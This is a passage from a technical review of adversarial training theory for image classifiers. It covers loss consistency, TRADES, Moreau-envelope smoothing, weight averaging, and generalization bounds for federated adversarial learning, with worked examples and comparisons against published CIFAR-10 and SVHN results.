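Frank describes an example in which both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. The labels are random, so the best possible adversarial error is 50%, which a constant classifier achieves. Suppose a model's score is 0.01 everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is −0.01. Every example is within ε of the centre, so an attacker can place any example with label 1 at the centre and any example with label −1 somewhere else, which makes the adversarial error 100%. But the adversarial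 logistic loss is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693, and it approaches that minimum as the scores approach zero.

The ramp loss avoids this. It is 1 when yf(x) is negative, falls linearly to 0 at some width w, and stays there. At a point where both labels are equally likely, the expected loss is ½ for a score beyond w and 1 for a score of zero, so minimising it favours a clear decision. Frank proves that, for losses that meet the condition, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. The constant is 2 for the ramp loss.

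Convex losses fail in this way only on unusual data. Frank's earlier work shows that, if the data have a probability density, common convex losses are consistent exactly when the best adversarial classifier is essentially unique. This means that, for any two best classifiers, every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also one of the best. In the ball example, "always 1" and "always −1" are both best, but the classifier that changes its answer only at the centre is one of the worst, so uniqueness fails. These results allow any classifier, and restricting the class can cause inconsistency in other ways.

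### A failure of TRADES

TRADES minimises the sum of an ordinary loss and a penalty:

ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/c) max ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The first ℓ is the cross-entropy between the output and the label. The second is the cross-entropy between the outputs on the original and attacked images, and c is the weight of this penalty.

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, find that neither TRADES nor adversarial cross-entropy is consistent in general. For adversarial cross-entropy, they rely on their earlier proof that no maximum of a convex loss has this property. For TRADES, they construct a problem with four points in the plane, linear classifiers θᵀx with ‖θ‖ = 1, and ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.1:

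| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| (0, −0.109) | 1 |
| (0.994, −0.109) | 1 |
| (0, 0.109) | −1 |
| (−0.994, 0.109) | −1 |

An attack succeeds if the margin yθᵀx is at most 0.1. The classifier θ = (0, −1) has a margin of 0.109 on all four points, so no attack succeeds. But a classifier that leans towards the outer points can have a margin of nearly 1 on them, and the logistic loss rewards this. The proof puts almost all the probability on the outer points, where the wrong choice would cause few errors. The problem also occurs when all four points are equally likely:

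| Classifier | Adversarial error | TRADES loss, c = 1 | Adversarial logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0% | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| (0.985, −0.170) | 50% | 1.02 | 0.54 |

Both losses prefer the classifier that an attacker can fool half the time.

The example depends on the restriction ‖θ‖ = 1. If both classifiers could multiply their scores by 1,000, the fully robust one would have a loss close to zero under either method, while the other would have a very large loss on the inner points. The adversarial logistic loss is at least log 2 on any point where an attack succeeds, so if the class contains models that bring this loss to zero, doing so also brings the adversarial error to zero. Neural networks can usually scale up their outputs, although weight decay and limited training time limit how much. The example is therefore a clear warning about restricted models but weaker evidence about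 large networks.

### Smooth adversarial losses

The alternative that Awasthi and colleagues propose separates the ordinary loss from the effect of the attack. Let Φ be a decreasing function whose slope is never steeper than some constant s. For two classes, the worst loss occurs at the perturbed input with the lowest margin, and the Lipschitz property limits how much higher it can be than the ordinary loss:

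max Φ(yf(x′)) ≤ Φ(yf(x)) + ν[yf(x) − min yf(x′)]

for any ν ≥ s, with the maximum and minimum over allowed perturbations. The right-hand side is the new loss. For several classes, the ordinary part adds up Φ over the differences between the correct class's score and each other score. The attack part is ν times the largest change that an attack can cause in the vector of these differences.

The attack part of these "smooth adversarial losses" still contains a maximum. For a binary linear classifier, it equals νε‖θ‖*, which has the same kinks as the norm in the adversarial loss. The construction does not guarantee a smoother optimisation problem in general, and its theoretical support comes from consistency.

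In the four-point problem, the attack part is constant because ‖θ‖ = 1. If Φ is the ramp loss with a width of 0.109, margins above 0.109 don't reduce the loss further, and only θ = (0, −1) reaches that margin on every point. The fully robust classifier is therefore the minimiser of the new loss.

For training, Awasthi and colleagues replace the ramp with a convex upper bound, such as a rescaled logistic loss, which again rewards large margins. If nine tenths of the probability is on the outer points, minimising the logistic version with the same width gives a classifier with a margin of about 0.09 on the inner points, where the attacker can fool it. The general theorem allows for this outcome. It bounds the excess adversarial error by the new loss minus the minimum of the smaller, worst-case ramp loss, plus terms that depend on the model class. That difference can stay above zero even when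 training minimises the new loss perfectly.

The clearest guarantees also assume that some model in the class has zero adversarial error. The researchers consider this plausible for deep networks because it isn't hard to reach 100% adversarial accuracy by training on the training and test sets together.

### Experiments against TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues compared their method, PSAL, with a well-tuned TRADES baseline under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. Both methods used the same wide residual networks and averaged the parameters over training. The researchers chose checkpoints on held-out images and repeated each run three times.

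| Dataset and network | Unaltered images, TRADES | Unaltered images, PSAL | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, PSAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.3% | 86.1% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.2% | 86.7% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.3% | 86.6% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.6% | 62.3% | 29.9% | 30.6% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.0% | 94.3% | 57.8% | 58.1% |

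PSAL raised accuracy on unaltered images by 1.3 to 1.7 points without reducing robustness. Its robustness gains under AutoAttack were small, and the 0.2-point gain on SVHN is about the size of the variation between runs. The gains under PGD were larger, at 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on SVHN. Since AutoAttack is the stronger test, part of the improvement under PGD probably arises because the loss is harder for PGD to maximise.

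The experimental settings also depart from the theory. For ten classes and a ramp of width 1, the derivation of the upper bound requires ν ≥ 3, but the CIFAR-10 and SVHN runs used ν = 1. They also squared the attack part. PSAL is a competitive training loss, but these results don't show that consistency is the reason.

### A lower loss can mean a higher error

Consistency concerns the limit in which the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. Real training stops earlier, so researchers compare imperfect models. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) find that a loss always ranks two models in the same order as their adversarial error only if it equals that error multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that depends on the label. Any such loss jumps at the decision boundary, so no continuous surrogate can rank every pair of models correctly.

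A classifier can have a lower adversarial loss than another and still make far more errors. Suppose one binary classifier gives every example a margin of 0.001 under attack. It makes no errors, and its adversarial logistic loss is 0.693. Another gives 99% of examples a margin of −0.001 and the rest a margin of 10. It misclassifies 99% of the examples but has a loss of 0.687. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible at every positive perturbation radius for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, they also found pairs of trained networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under attack had the higher classification error under attack. A smoothing method that lowers the adversarial loss therefore needs a separate test of robust accuracy.

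### Choosing the bandwidth for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, a smooth loss can approach the adversarial error directly. If the dual norm ‖θ‖* is fixed at 1, the worst attack lowers the margin by exactly ε, so the adversarial error is the probability that yθᵀx ≤ ε. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, replaces this sudden threshold with a gradual one:

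average of Q((yθᵀx − ε)/b) over the training examples

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The bandwidth b sets how gradual the change from error to success is. This smooths the jump in the classification error. Fixing ‖θ‖* has already taken the kinks of the norm out of the loss and put them into the constraint. For ℓ2 attacks, the constraint set is a sphere, which has no kinks, so standard smooth methods apply. For ℓ∞ attacks it has corners.

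The loss isn't convex, so the negative results about convex losses don't apply. Dohmatob proves that if b and (d/n) log n both go to zero as the dataset grows, the adversarial error of the loss's minimiser approaches the best achievable by any linear classifier. The proof assumes that margins don't concentrate at any single value. Smoothing is mainly inaccurate for examples whose margin is within about b of ε, and under this assumption the share of such examples goes to zero with b.

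Any rate of shrinking is enough for consistency, but a fast rate of learning needs more. If the margins have a bounded density, b must shrink somewhat faster than √(d log n/n). The excess adversarial error is then of order

√(d log n/n)

which, apart from the logarithm, is the best possible order even without an attacker.

The smaller bandwidth b needed for this accuracy makes the loss harder to optimise. The curvature of the loss can be as high as 0.24K/b², where K is the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the training data. With d = 20, the formula √(d log n/n) gives a bandwidth of 0.96 for 100 examples and 0.14 for 10,000. The bound on the curvature therefore rises about fiftyfold, and the loss becomes rougher as the data grow. If b shrinks more slowly, the problem stays easier to optimise and the estimate is still consistent, but the error may fall more slowly.

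In simulations with 20 inputs, this bandwidth brought the adversarial error close to the theoretical optimum as n grew from 100 to 10,000. Dohmatob also tested a fixed bandwidth of 1 on two-dimensional data whose coordinates had standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. With the fixed bandwidth, the error stayed above the optimum no matter how many examples the classifier had, while with the shrinking bandwidth it reached the optimum. The optimiser is only guaranteed to find a stationary point of the non-convex loss, but it found the global minimum every time in these experiments. It is an open question whether the same approach works for neural networks, because their margins under attack have no simple formula.

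## Can the loss be smoothed without moving its minimisers?

Parameter noise moves the minimum of the adversarial loss when the kink there is lopsided, and many surrogates can move it too. The Moreau envelope, which the French mathematician Jean-Jacques Moreau introduced in 1965, smooths a loss but leaves its minimisers where they are. If f(w) is the adversarial training loss at parameters w, the envelope at u is

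M(u) = min over w of [f(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖²]

The minimisation looks for a low loss near u and charges for the distance moved. A smaller p makes distance cheaper and smooths more.

### The envelope of a V

Take f(w) = |w|. If u is more than 1/p from zero, the best w lies 1/p closer to zero than u, because beyond that distance the penalty rises faster than the loss falls. If u is within 1/p of zero, the best w is zero itself. Therefore

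M(u) = pu²/2 for |u| ≤ 1/p, and |u| − 1/(2p) otherwise

Smoothing replaces the kink with a parabola whose minimum is still at zero. Parameter noise of radius γ = 1/p gives the same curve, shifted up by 1/(2p).

The two methods can place the minimum differently when a kink is asymmetric. In the earlier worked example, h(θ) = (|θ − 1| + 0.5|θ|)², the slope jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 at the minimum, θ = 1. With p = 10, the best w is exactly 1 for every u from 0.95 to 1.15, and the envelope there is 0.25 + 5(u − 1)². The envelope's minimum is therefore still at 1, whereas smoothing with noise of radius 0.1 moved the minimum to 0.95.

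### Why the minimisers stay put

Let f* be the lowest value of f. Setting w = u makes the penalty zero, so M(u) ≤ f(u). The penalty is never negative, so M(u) ≥ f*. Therefore, M(u) = f* whenever u minimises f. Conversely, if M(u) = f*, the best w must have a loss of f* and a penalty of zero, so w = u and u minimises f. The proof assumes that a best w exists, but not that f is convex.

The value of the loss does change away from the minimisers, by at most L²/(2p) if f is L-Lipschitz.

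Smoothness needs an extra condition. Suppose f is weakly convex with constant l, which is at most L_θ for the adversarial loss of a smooth model. If p > l, the penalty outweighs any downward curvature, so there is a single best point w(u), and the envelope has the gradient

∇M(u) = p(u − w(u))

| Training loss | Lipschitz constant of the envelope's gradient | Strongest downward curvature |
|---|---|---|
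| Convex | p | None |
| Weakly convex, p > l | The larger of p and pl/(p − l) | pl/(p − l) |

The last entry is larger than l, so the envelope can bend downwards more sharply than the original loss, as *A Smooth Approximation Framework for Weakly Convex Optimization* (2025) points out. The limit on downward curvature rises from l to 1.5l when p = 3l, and to 11l when p = 1.1l.

None of these constants contains the number of parameters d. Keeping the bias below a requires p = L²/(2a), whereas the corresponding constant for parameter noise is L²√d/a. The envelope can avoid the factor √d because weak convexity makes its inner problem tractable. However, computing each gradient of M requires solving an optimisation problem over all the training data.

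### What a small envelope gradient means

Unlike the slope of |w|, the envelope's gradient shrinks near the minimum, so *Convergence of a Stochastic Gradient Method with Momentum for Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) uses it to measure progress. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) show in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* that if ‖∇M(u)‖ = ν, the point w(u) is ν/p away from u, has a loss no higher than f(u), and has a subgradient with norm at most ν. For example, if p = 10 and ν = 0.1, an almost stationary point of the original loss lies within 0.01 of u. This is easier to interpret than Goldstein stationarity, which only requires some average of gradients from nearby points to be almost zero.

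The same work weakens the case for computing the envelope at all. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that ordinary stochastic subgradient descent on f, with no smoothing, reduces the envelope's gradient norm to ν in O(1/ν⁴) steps. SGD on a smooth non-convex loss has a guarantee of the same order. So if the attacks are exact and the model is smooth, adversarial training with SGD already approximately descends the envelope. Computing the envelope therefore needs another justification, and stability is the obvious candidate.

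The gradient of M is zero exactly where w(u) = u, which for p > l happens only at stationary points of f. The envelope therefore preserves all of these points, including any that overfit the training set. If f has a unique minimiser, training either loss to convergence gives the same model, with the same generalization gap. Any improvement on new data must come from the path training takes and where it stops.

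### The algorithm

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turn the envelope into a training method with two copies of the parameters, w and u:

1. Draw a batch of examples, attack the model with parameters w, and compute the parameter gradient v at the attacked inputs.
2. Update w ← w − c[v + p(w − u)], where c is the inner step size. The second term pulls w back towards u.
3. Repeat these steps N times, so that w approaches w(u).
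4. Move u part of the way: u ← u + αp(w − u). Then return to step 1.

Step 4 is gradient descent on M with step size α, using the current w in place of the exact w(u). The method resembles EntropySGD, but it moves towards the single neighbour with the lowest loss plus penalty rather than the average of the low-loss neighbours.

If α = 1/p, step 4 moves u all the way to w. This is the proximal point method. *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems* (2020) describes the equivalence between a gradient step on the envelope and a proximal step.

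### Smoothing each example separately

Moreau–Yosida smoothing, which replaces a loss with its envelope, can move the minimum of the average loss when it is applied to each example separately. This might seem simpler than smoothing the average, since SGD normally handles one example at a time, but the average of the envelopes is not the envelope of the average. If one example has the loss 2|w| and another has |w − 1|, their average is lowest at w = 0. With p = 10, the average of their envelopes is lowest at w = 0.1, where the first envelope's slope of 1 cancels the second's slope of −1. The envelope of the average keeps its minimum at 0.

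This bias disappears for convex losses if one set of parameters minimises every example's loss at once, according to *The Power of Extrapolation in Federated Learning* (2024). Adversarial training is often far from meeting this condition, since networks can misclassify many of their attacked training images, as they did in Xing and colleagues' experiments.

Each example's envelope also has its own inner problem. To resume from the last solution when an example is drawn again, an algorithm has to store a copy of the parameters for every example. With 10 million parameters and 50,000 images, that is 500 billion numbers, compared with 20 million for w and u. Solving each problem from scratch avoids this storage but requires a new series of attacks for every example drawn.

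For convex losses, each separate envelope is p-smooth and L-Lipschitz, so SGD on these envelopes satisfies the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues for step sizes α up to 2/p. The envelope of the whole loss gives a stability bound of the same order without the bias of the separate envelopes.

The stochastic proximal point method also draws one example at a time. It moves to the minimiser of that example's penalised loss, which is the same as taking a step of size 1/p on the envelope of the example's loss. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's guarantee of order 1/ν⁴ also covers this method, with step sizes chosen to suit the number of steps. In their experiments, the method was much less sensitive to the choice of step size than subgradient descent. They didn't test it on adversarial training, where each step would need several attacks on the same image.

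### How the ε term disappears

The ε term in the 2022 bound of Xiao and colleagues disappears when the loss is replaced by its envelope, because the envelope's upward curvature never exceeds p, however sharp the kinks in the original loss are.

Take two training sets that differ in one example and the same u. The two penalised losses differ only in that example's share, which changes their slopes by at most 2L/n. Both curve upwards with a curvature of at least p − l, so their minimisers are at most

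2L / (n(p − l))

apart. For a convex loss, l = 0, and one outer step adds at most αp times this distance, or 2αL/n, to the separation between the runs. The envelope is smooth and convex, so the step adds nothing else when α ≤ 2/p. After T outer steps,

generalization gap ≤ 2L²αT/n

which has the same form as the bound for a smooth ordinary loss. The perturbation radius can still matter through L.

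For weakly convex losses, the envelope's downward curvature can also multiply the distance between the runs, by up to 1 + αpl/(p − l) per step. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues control this with shrinking steps and prove a bound of order

T^q/n

provided that p > l and that each inner solution is within a distance of order 1/n of w(u). The exponent q depends on the step sizes and the curvature. If α = 1/(pt) at outer step t, the multiplications build up to about T^q with q = l/(p − l). For p = 3l this is √T.

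The condition p > l is hard to check for a deep network because nobody knows l. If the network has ordinary ReLU units, the loss may not be weakly convex for any l, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

### When the inner solution is inaccurate

With SGD as the inner method, the distance from w to w(u) shrinks like 1/√N after N inner steps. Reaching an accuracy of 1/n therefore takes about n² inner steps per outer step, or n passes over the data. In practice, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues use one pass.

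Suppose the loss is convex and each inner solution misses its target by a distance e. Each run's outer step is then off by up to αpe, and the bound becomes

generalization gap ≤ 2L²αT/n + 2LpeαT

With L = p = 1, αT = 10 and n = 50,000, the first term is 0.0004. If e = 1/n, the second term is also 0.0004. If e = 1/√n, a rough estimate for one pass, the second term is 0.09. The inner error then contributes over 200 times as much as the first term, which is the one the theorem is meant to leave. The bound still shrinks with more data, but only as 1/√n. It may be too pessimistic, since two runs that draw their examples in the same order probably make similar errors, which would partly cancel.

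Full accuracy also takes a lot of computation, because a single outer step then requires about as many inner steps as Bassily and colleagues need for a whole run of plain SGD.

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Arora study the same trade-off for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, training only the lower layer. Their networks are so wide that the adversarial loss is almost convex, with l proportional to one over the square root of the width, which allows a constant step size. They call the shrinking steps in the earlier theorem potentially impractical, because approximating the original loss closely requires a large p, which makes the permitted step, 1/(pt), tiny.

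Let a be the amount by which the attack misses the highest loss, and b the amount by which the inner solution misses the lowest penalised loss. Apart from constants, the distance between two runs after T steps of full-batch training is at most

- α√T + αT/n + √(aαT) for ordinary adversarial training
- αT/n + αT√(pb) for training on the envelope

The envelope removes the α√T term that kinks cause, but the error term that replaces it is smaller than the original only if pb is below about 1/T. With T = 10,000 steps and p = 100, b must be below about one millionth.

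Zhang and colleagues also bound the robust loss on new data, and in this bound the envelope method loses its advantage over ordinary training. With suitable settings, both methods reach a loss of at most 1.1 times that of any chosen comparison network, plus terms of order 1/√T. The guarantee holds for up to about n² steps for both methods if the attacks and inner solutions are accurate enough. But p must grow like √T to approximate the original loss closely, so the envelope method has to take steps as small as those of ordinary training. Each of its steps also takes more computation, because it contains a whole adversarial training problem.

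### Results on CIFAR-10

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare their envelope method with SGD. Replacing SGD with the envelope method raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.66% with the adversarial loss and from 51.91% to 55.23% with TRADES. With extra unlabelled images, the envelope method reached 62.76%, compared with 58.41% for SGD with the adversarial loss and 59.45% for SGD with TRADES.

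These comparisons are not controlled. The four baseline figures come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020), which used early stopping and tested against AutoAttack combined with another strong attack. The extra attack matters little, since it lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on the CIFAR-10 networks for which the paper reports ℓ∞ results with and without it. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks could matter more.

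The larger problem is that step 4 of the algorithm is a form of weight averaging. Rewritten, it reads

u ← τu + (1 − τ)w, with τ = 1 − αp

so u is a moving average of the points that w visits. With the step sizes α = 1/(pt), it is exactly the plain average of all the inner solutions so far.

Stochastic weight averaging does the same without an envelope. It runs ordinary SGD on w and keeps an average of the parameters, which adds almost no computation because it needs no further attacks. The envelope method adds only the pull of w towards u. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed weight averaging against overfitting in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, as a substitute for an ensemble, since adversarially training several networks takes a very large amount of computation. They report better robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

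### Averaging without the envelope

Gowal and colleagues measured the effect of averaging alone against the same early-stopped baseline of 50.80%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports a similar comparison for a deeper network, with three runs per result.

| Loss | Addition to SGD | Robust accuracy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
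| Adversarial | Envelope method | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial | Averaging, 28-layer network | 50.8% | 52.1–52.3% |
| Adversarial | Averaging, 34-layer network | 51.4% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | Envelope method | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| TRADES | Averaging, 34-layer network | 53.2% | 54.3% |

The range in the second row covers values of τ from 0.995 to 0.999. Shorter averages helped less, and with τ = 0.95 accuracy was slightly below the baseline. Averaging doesn't reliably help with every loss either. In the 34-layer experiments, it lowered the robust accuracy of MART, a variant that puts more weight on misclassified examples, from 51.0% to 48.9%.

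With the adversarial loss, plain averaging did at least as well as the envelope method. With TRADES, the envelope method gained 3.3 points and averaging gained 1.2, but differences in training could affect this comparison the most. With extra data, Gowal and colleagues reached the same 62.76% without a penalty or an inner problem, by combining TRADES and averaging with a smooth activation function and a retuned training recipe.

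The best evidence comes from the envelope method's ablations. Setting p = 0 removes the penalty that pulls towards u, and so the envelope, leaving only averaging. This gave a robust accuracy of 63.17%, while other values of p gave between 62.40% and 63.86%. Raising τ from 0 (no averaging) to 0.995 increased robust accuracy from 56.86% to 63.17%. Averaging therefore accounts for 6.3 points and the penalty for at most 0.7.

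Kinks could still partly explain why averaging works. On the V, gradient descent that bounces between 0.05 and −0.05 has an average position of zero. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues already described weight averaging as a way to promote stability, although in their theory it only halves the bound and leaves the ε term in place. But averaging also cancels the noise from random batches, which is present even on a perfectly smooth loss. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so it mattered less when training stopped.

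## Which smoothing approximation gives the smallest generalization error?

Ding, An and colleagues (2024) rank averaging over parameter noise first in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?* (AAAI 2025), which appears to be the only direct comparison of smoothing approximations. They study federated learning, in which many clients train one model together without pooling their data.

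### Training without pooling the data

One round of federated adversarial training goes as follows:

1. A server sends the current parameters θ to m clients.
2. Each client starts from θ and runs K steps of adversarial training on its own examples.
3. The server replaces θ with the average of the clients' results.

In this setting, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of examples that the client with the least data has. If all clients have the same number of examples, mn is the size of the whole dataset.

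Clients usually have different kinds of data, so training moves their parameters in different directions. Ding and colleagues measure the differences in data with a number D based on total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. D is the largest of three such distances over all clients: between a client's attacked and original data, between its original data and everyone's, and between everyone's attacked and original data. They prove that a client's gradient differs from the overall gradient by at most (2L_zε + 6L)D.

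D therefore depends on both the attack and the differences between clients. If attacked images never coincide with natural ones, D is 1 even when all clients draw from the same distribution and their expected gradients are equal. The bound still holds in that case, but it doesn't reflect how much the clients differ.

### Three approximations, two algorithms

**Surrogate smoothness approximation (SSA)** is ordinary adversarial training. The surrogate meant to replace the adversarial loss h is the maximum of g(θ; z′) over all z′ within ε of z, which is h itself, so nothing becomes smoother. Only the analysis changes, because it assumes η-approximate smoothness, as Xiao and colleagues did in 2022. The maximum creates the kinks in the loss, although the paper says it helps smooth out sharp gradients.

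**Randomized smoothness approximation (RSA)** averages h over parameter noise drawn from a ball of radius γ. Each client estimates the gradient from Q noisy copies of the model and must run a separate attack on each copy.

**Over-parameterized smoothness approximation (OPSA)** is an assumption about the network. It considers a two-layer network with s hidden units,

f(x) = μ₁φ(w₁ᵀx) + … + μ_sφ(w_sᵀx)

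where each μ is fixed at 1/√s or −1/√s, training changes only the weights w, and φ is a smooth, bounded activation function. The paper argues that h is smooth for such networks, which would make any approximation unnecessary. The training steps are the same as in SSA.

Only RSA changes how the model trains. SSA and OPSA are two analyses of the same algorithm, applied to different networks.

### The three bounds

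Each bound on the generalization gap is a sum of up to three terms. Leaving out constants, they are:

| Method | Approximation error | Starting loss | Differences between clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | εT log T | T√(Δ log T)/(mn) | T log T · (1 + ε)D/(mn) |
| RSA | T^(1/4) log T/√Q | T^(3/4)√Δ/(mn) | T((1 + ε)D)^(1/3)/(mn) |
| OPSA | None | √(TΔ)/(mn) | T(1 + ε²√s)D/(mn) |

Logarithms are natural, and Δ is how far the loss starts above its minimum.

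As in the earlier stability proofs, the proof compares two runs trained on datasets that differ in one example. SSA's approximation error comes from kinks, which can push the runs apart at every step. RSA's comes from sampling, because an average of Q noisy gradients differs from the true average by order 1/√Q. The terms in Δ and D limit the size of the gradients, which limits how far the runs separate when a client draws the differing example.

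Neither approximation error shrinks with more data. SSA's proof adds η even at steps where the runs coincide. RSA's proof likewise adds up the sampling errors from before a client draws the differing example, although these errors cancel if the runs use the same parameter noise.

OPSA's width factor comes from summing s units, each contributing up to a constant divided by √s, which can produce an output of order √s. The parameter gradient can then change by order √s when the input changes. According to the paper's lemma, this sensitivity doesn't vanish as ε goes to zero, so an attack of size ε should contribute a term of order ε√s as well as ε²√s. At ε = 8/255, ε√s is about 32 times the theorem's factor of ε²√s.

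The theorem also requires a very wide network. With a fixed step size, s must grow at least as fast as T², so √s grows like T and OPSA's last term grows like T². For large T, the bounds are therefore of order T for RSA, T log T for SSA and T² for OPSA. Ding and colleagues conclude that RSA is the most effective method and that OPSA has the largest generalization error.

### The ranking at realistic sizes

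The orders of growth describe what happens as T goes to infinity with the dataset fixed. For 1,000 rounds with ε = 8/255, mn = 50,000, Δ = 1, the largest possible D of 1 and s = T², the terms are:

| Method | Approximation error | Starting loss | Differences between clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 217 | 0.053 | 0.14 |
| RSA, Q = 1 | 39 | 0.0036 | 0.020 |
| RSA, Q = 16 | 9.7 | 0.0036 | 0.020 |
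| OPSA | None | 0.0006 | 0.040 |

RSA's approximation error is 5.6 times smaller than SSA's with one sample and 22 times smaller with 16. The factor log T appears in both, so SSA's is smaller whenever

ε < 1/(T^(3/4)√Q)

After 1,000 rounds, this threshold is 0.0056 for Q = 1 and 0.0014 for Q = 16, or about 1.4 and 0.36 on the 0–255 pixel scale. After 100 rounds with Q = 1, it is 0.032, almost exactly the usual radius of 8/255, so the two methods tie at that radius.

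OPSA has by far the smallest bound here because all its terms have mn in the denominator, although the paper ranks it last. Its bound totals about 0.04, or 0.65 if ε√s replaces ε²√s. With the theorem's factor, it exceeds RSA's bound at Q = 1 only after about 100,000 rounds.

These figures omit constants, so they aren't predictions of the gap, and unequal constants could reverse any of the comparisons. This matters especially for RSA, because one of its omitted constants is γ/√d.

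### Where the powers of T come from

RSA's T^(1/4) looks like a benefit of smoothing, but it comes from the step-size rule. On a non-convex loss that is β-smooth, K local steps can multiply the distance between two runs by up to exp(αβK). SSA's theorem uses step sizes of at most

α = 1/(βK(t + 1))

at round t, so the distance can grow by a factor of exp(1/(t + 1)) per round. Over T rounds, these factors multiply to about T.

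The step size in RSA's theorem has an extra factor of 4 in the denominator, so the growth factor per round is exp(1/(4(t + 1))). Over T rounds, these factors multiply to about T^(1/4). Replacing the 4 with an 8 would give about T^(1/8).

Applying the same extra 4 to SSA changes its approximation error to εT^(1/4) log T, which is about 1.2 instead of 217 in the numerical example. RSA would then need more than 1/ε², or about 1,000, samples per step to have a smaller error. The ranking of SSA and RSA in these bounds therefore depends on a difference in step sizes unrelated to smoothing.

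### A small gap from tiny steps

RSA's rule also uses the smoothness constant of the averaged loss, cL√d/γ, where c is a constant close to 1. Its steps can be no larger than

α = γ/(4cKL√d(t + 1))

Gradients of h have norm at most L, so the K local steps of round t move a client's parameters by at most γ/(4c√d(t + 1)). Averaging the clients can't increase this distance. With γ = 0.01, 10 million parameters and c = 1, the model moves at most 0.000006 from its starting point in 1,000 rounds, whatever L and K are. Moving a distance of 1 could take a number of rounds with more than 500,000 digits. Under SSA's rule, the model can move up to 7.5L/β in 1,000 rounds.

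With L = 1, restoring the constants reduces RSA's approximation error from 39 to about 0.00006. The guarantee is then very strong, but mainly because the model hardly trains.

Two runs that start together can't end further apart than the sum of the distances they travel, which gives a tighter limit of 0.000012 in this example. In general, RSA's approximation error is about T^(1/4)/√Q times this limit, so it improves on the limit only if Q exceeds √T. For 1,000 rounds, that requires at least 32 samples, but the paper recommends no more than five. SSA's bound has the same weakness. With L = L_z = β = 1, its approximation error is over 400, although two runs can't be more than about 15 apart.

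A bound on the generalization gap also leaves out the training loss, which would barely fall with such small steps, and the approximation bias that the noise introduces, which can be up to Lγ. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning*, describe generalization in this setting as a trade-off between stability and optimisation. They note that existing studies often look at how well the model fits its training data or at stability. A ranking of methods for users would need to cover both.

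### Does a wide network remove the kinks?

OPSA's bound has no approximation error because the paper treats h as smooth. But the paper's lemma bounds the second derivatives of the ordinary loss only at a fixed attacked input, so it doesn't rule out kinks in h caused by the maximum over attacks.

A wide network can reproduce the earlier worked example. Let the activation function be tanh, which is smooth and bounded, and let the network have one input and an even number of hidden units s. Half of the units have output weight 1/√s and input weight θ/√s, and the other half have the same weights with the opposite signs. The output is

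f(x) = √s · tanh(θx/√s)

which approaches θx as s grows. The length of the weight vector is |θ|, so a change in θ equals the distance moved in parameter space.

The loss is ½(f(x) − y)², with x = 1, y = 1 and ε = 0.5 as before. For a very wide network, the worst input switches from 0.5 to 1.5 near θ = 1, and the slope of h jumps from about −0.25 to 0.75. Adding more units doesn't shrink the jump. The network meets OPSA's assumptions, but its adversarial loss has no finite smoothness constant, so the curvature bound no longer holds after maximizing over the allowed inputs.

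Zhang and colleagues study very similar two-layer networks, and their bound for ordinary adversarial training keeps the α√T term that kinks cause.

*Federated Adversarial Learning* (2022), which Ding and colleagues cite for OPSA, also studies over-parameterized networks. It proves that federated adversarial training can reach a small loss with suitable step sizes and enough rounds, even when clients have different data. This result is about convergence, so the argument about the generalization gap is still missing.

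### Experiments on SVHN

Ding and colleagues tested the methods on SVHN. Each client ran three passes over its own data per round, using ten-step ℓ∞ PGD attacks and a constant learning rate of 0.01. They measured the generalization gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy on attacked images.

They grouped the data by label, assigned each client its own part, and mixed in a% from each other client's part. The clients' data differ more when a is smaller. With 40 clients and a = 2, each client takes 22% of its data from its own part and 2% from each of the others, which is close to an even split.

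| What varied | Clients | Data mixing, a | Perturbation radius | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation radius | 40 | 2 | Varied | Larger radius, larger gap |
| Differences between clients | 40 | Varied | 1 | More different data, larger gap |
| Number of clients | Varied | 1 | 1 | More clients, smaller gap |

The radii are presumably on the 0–255 scale, since a radius of 1 on the 0–1 scale would let an attacker turn any image into any other.

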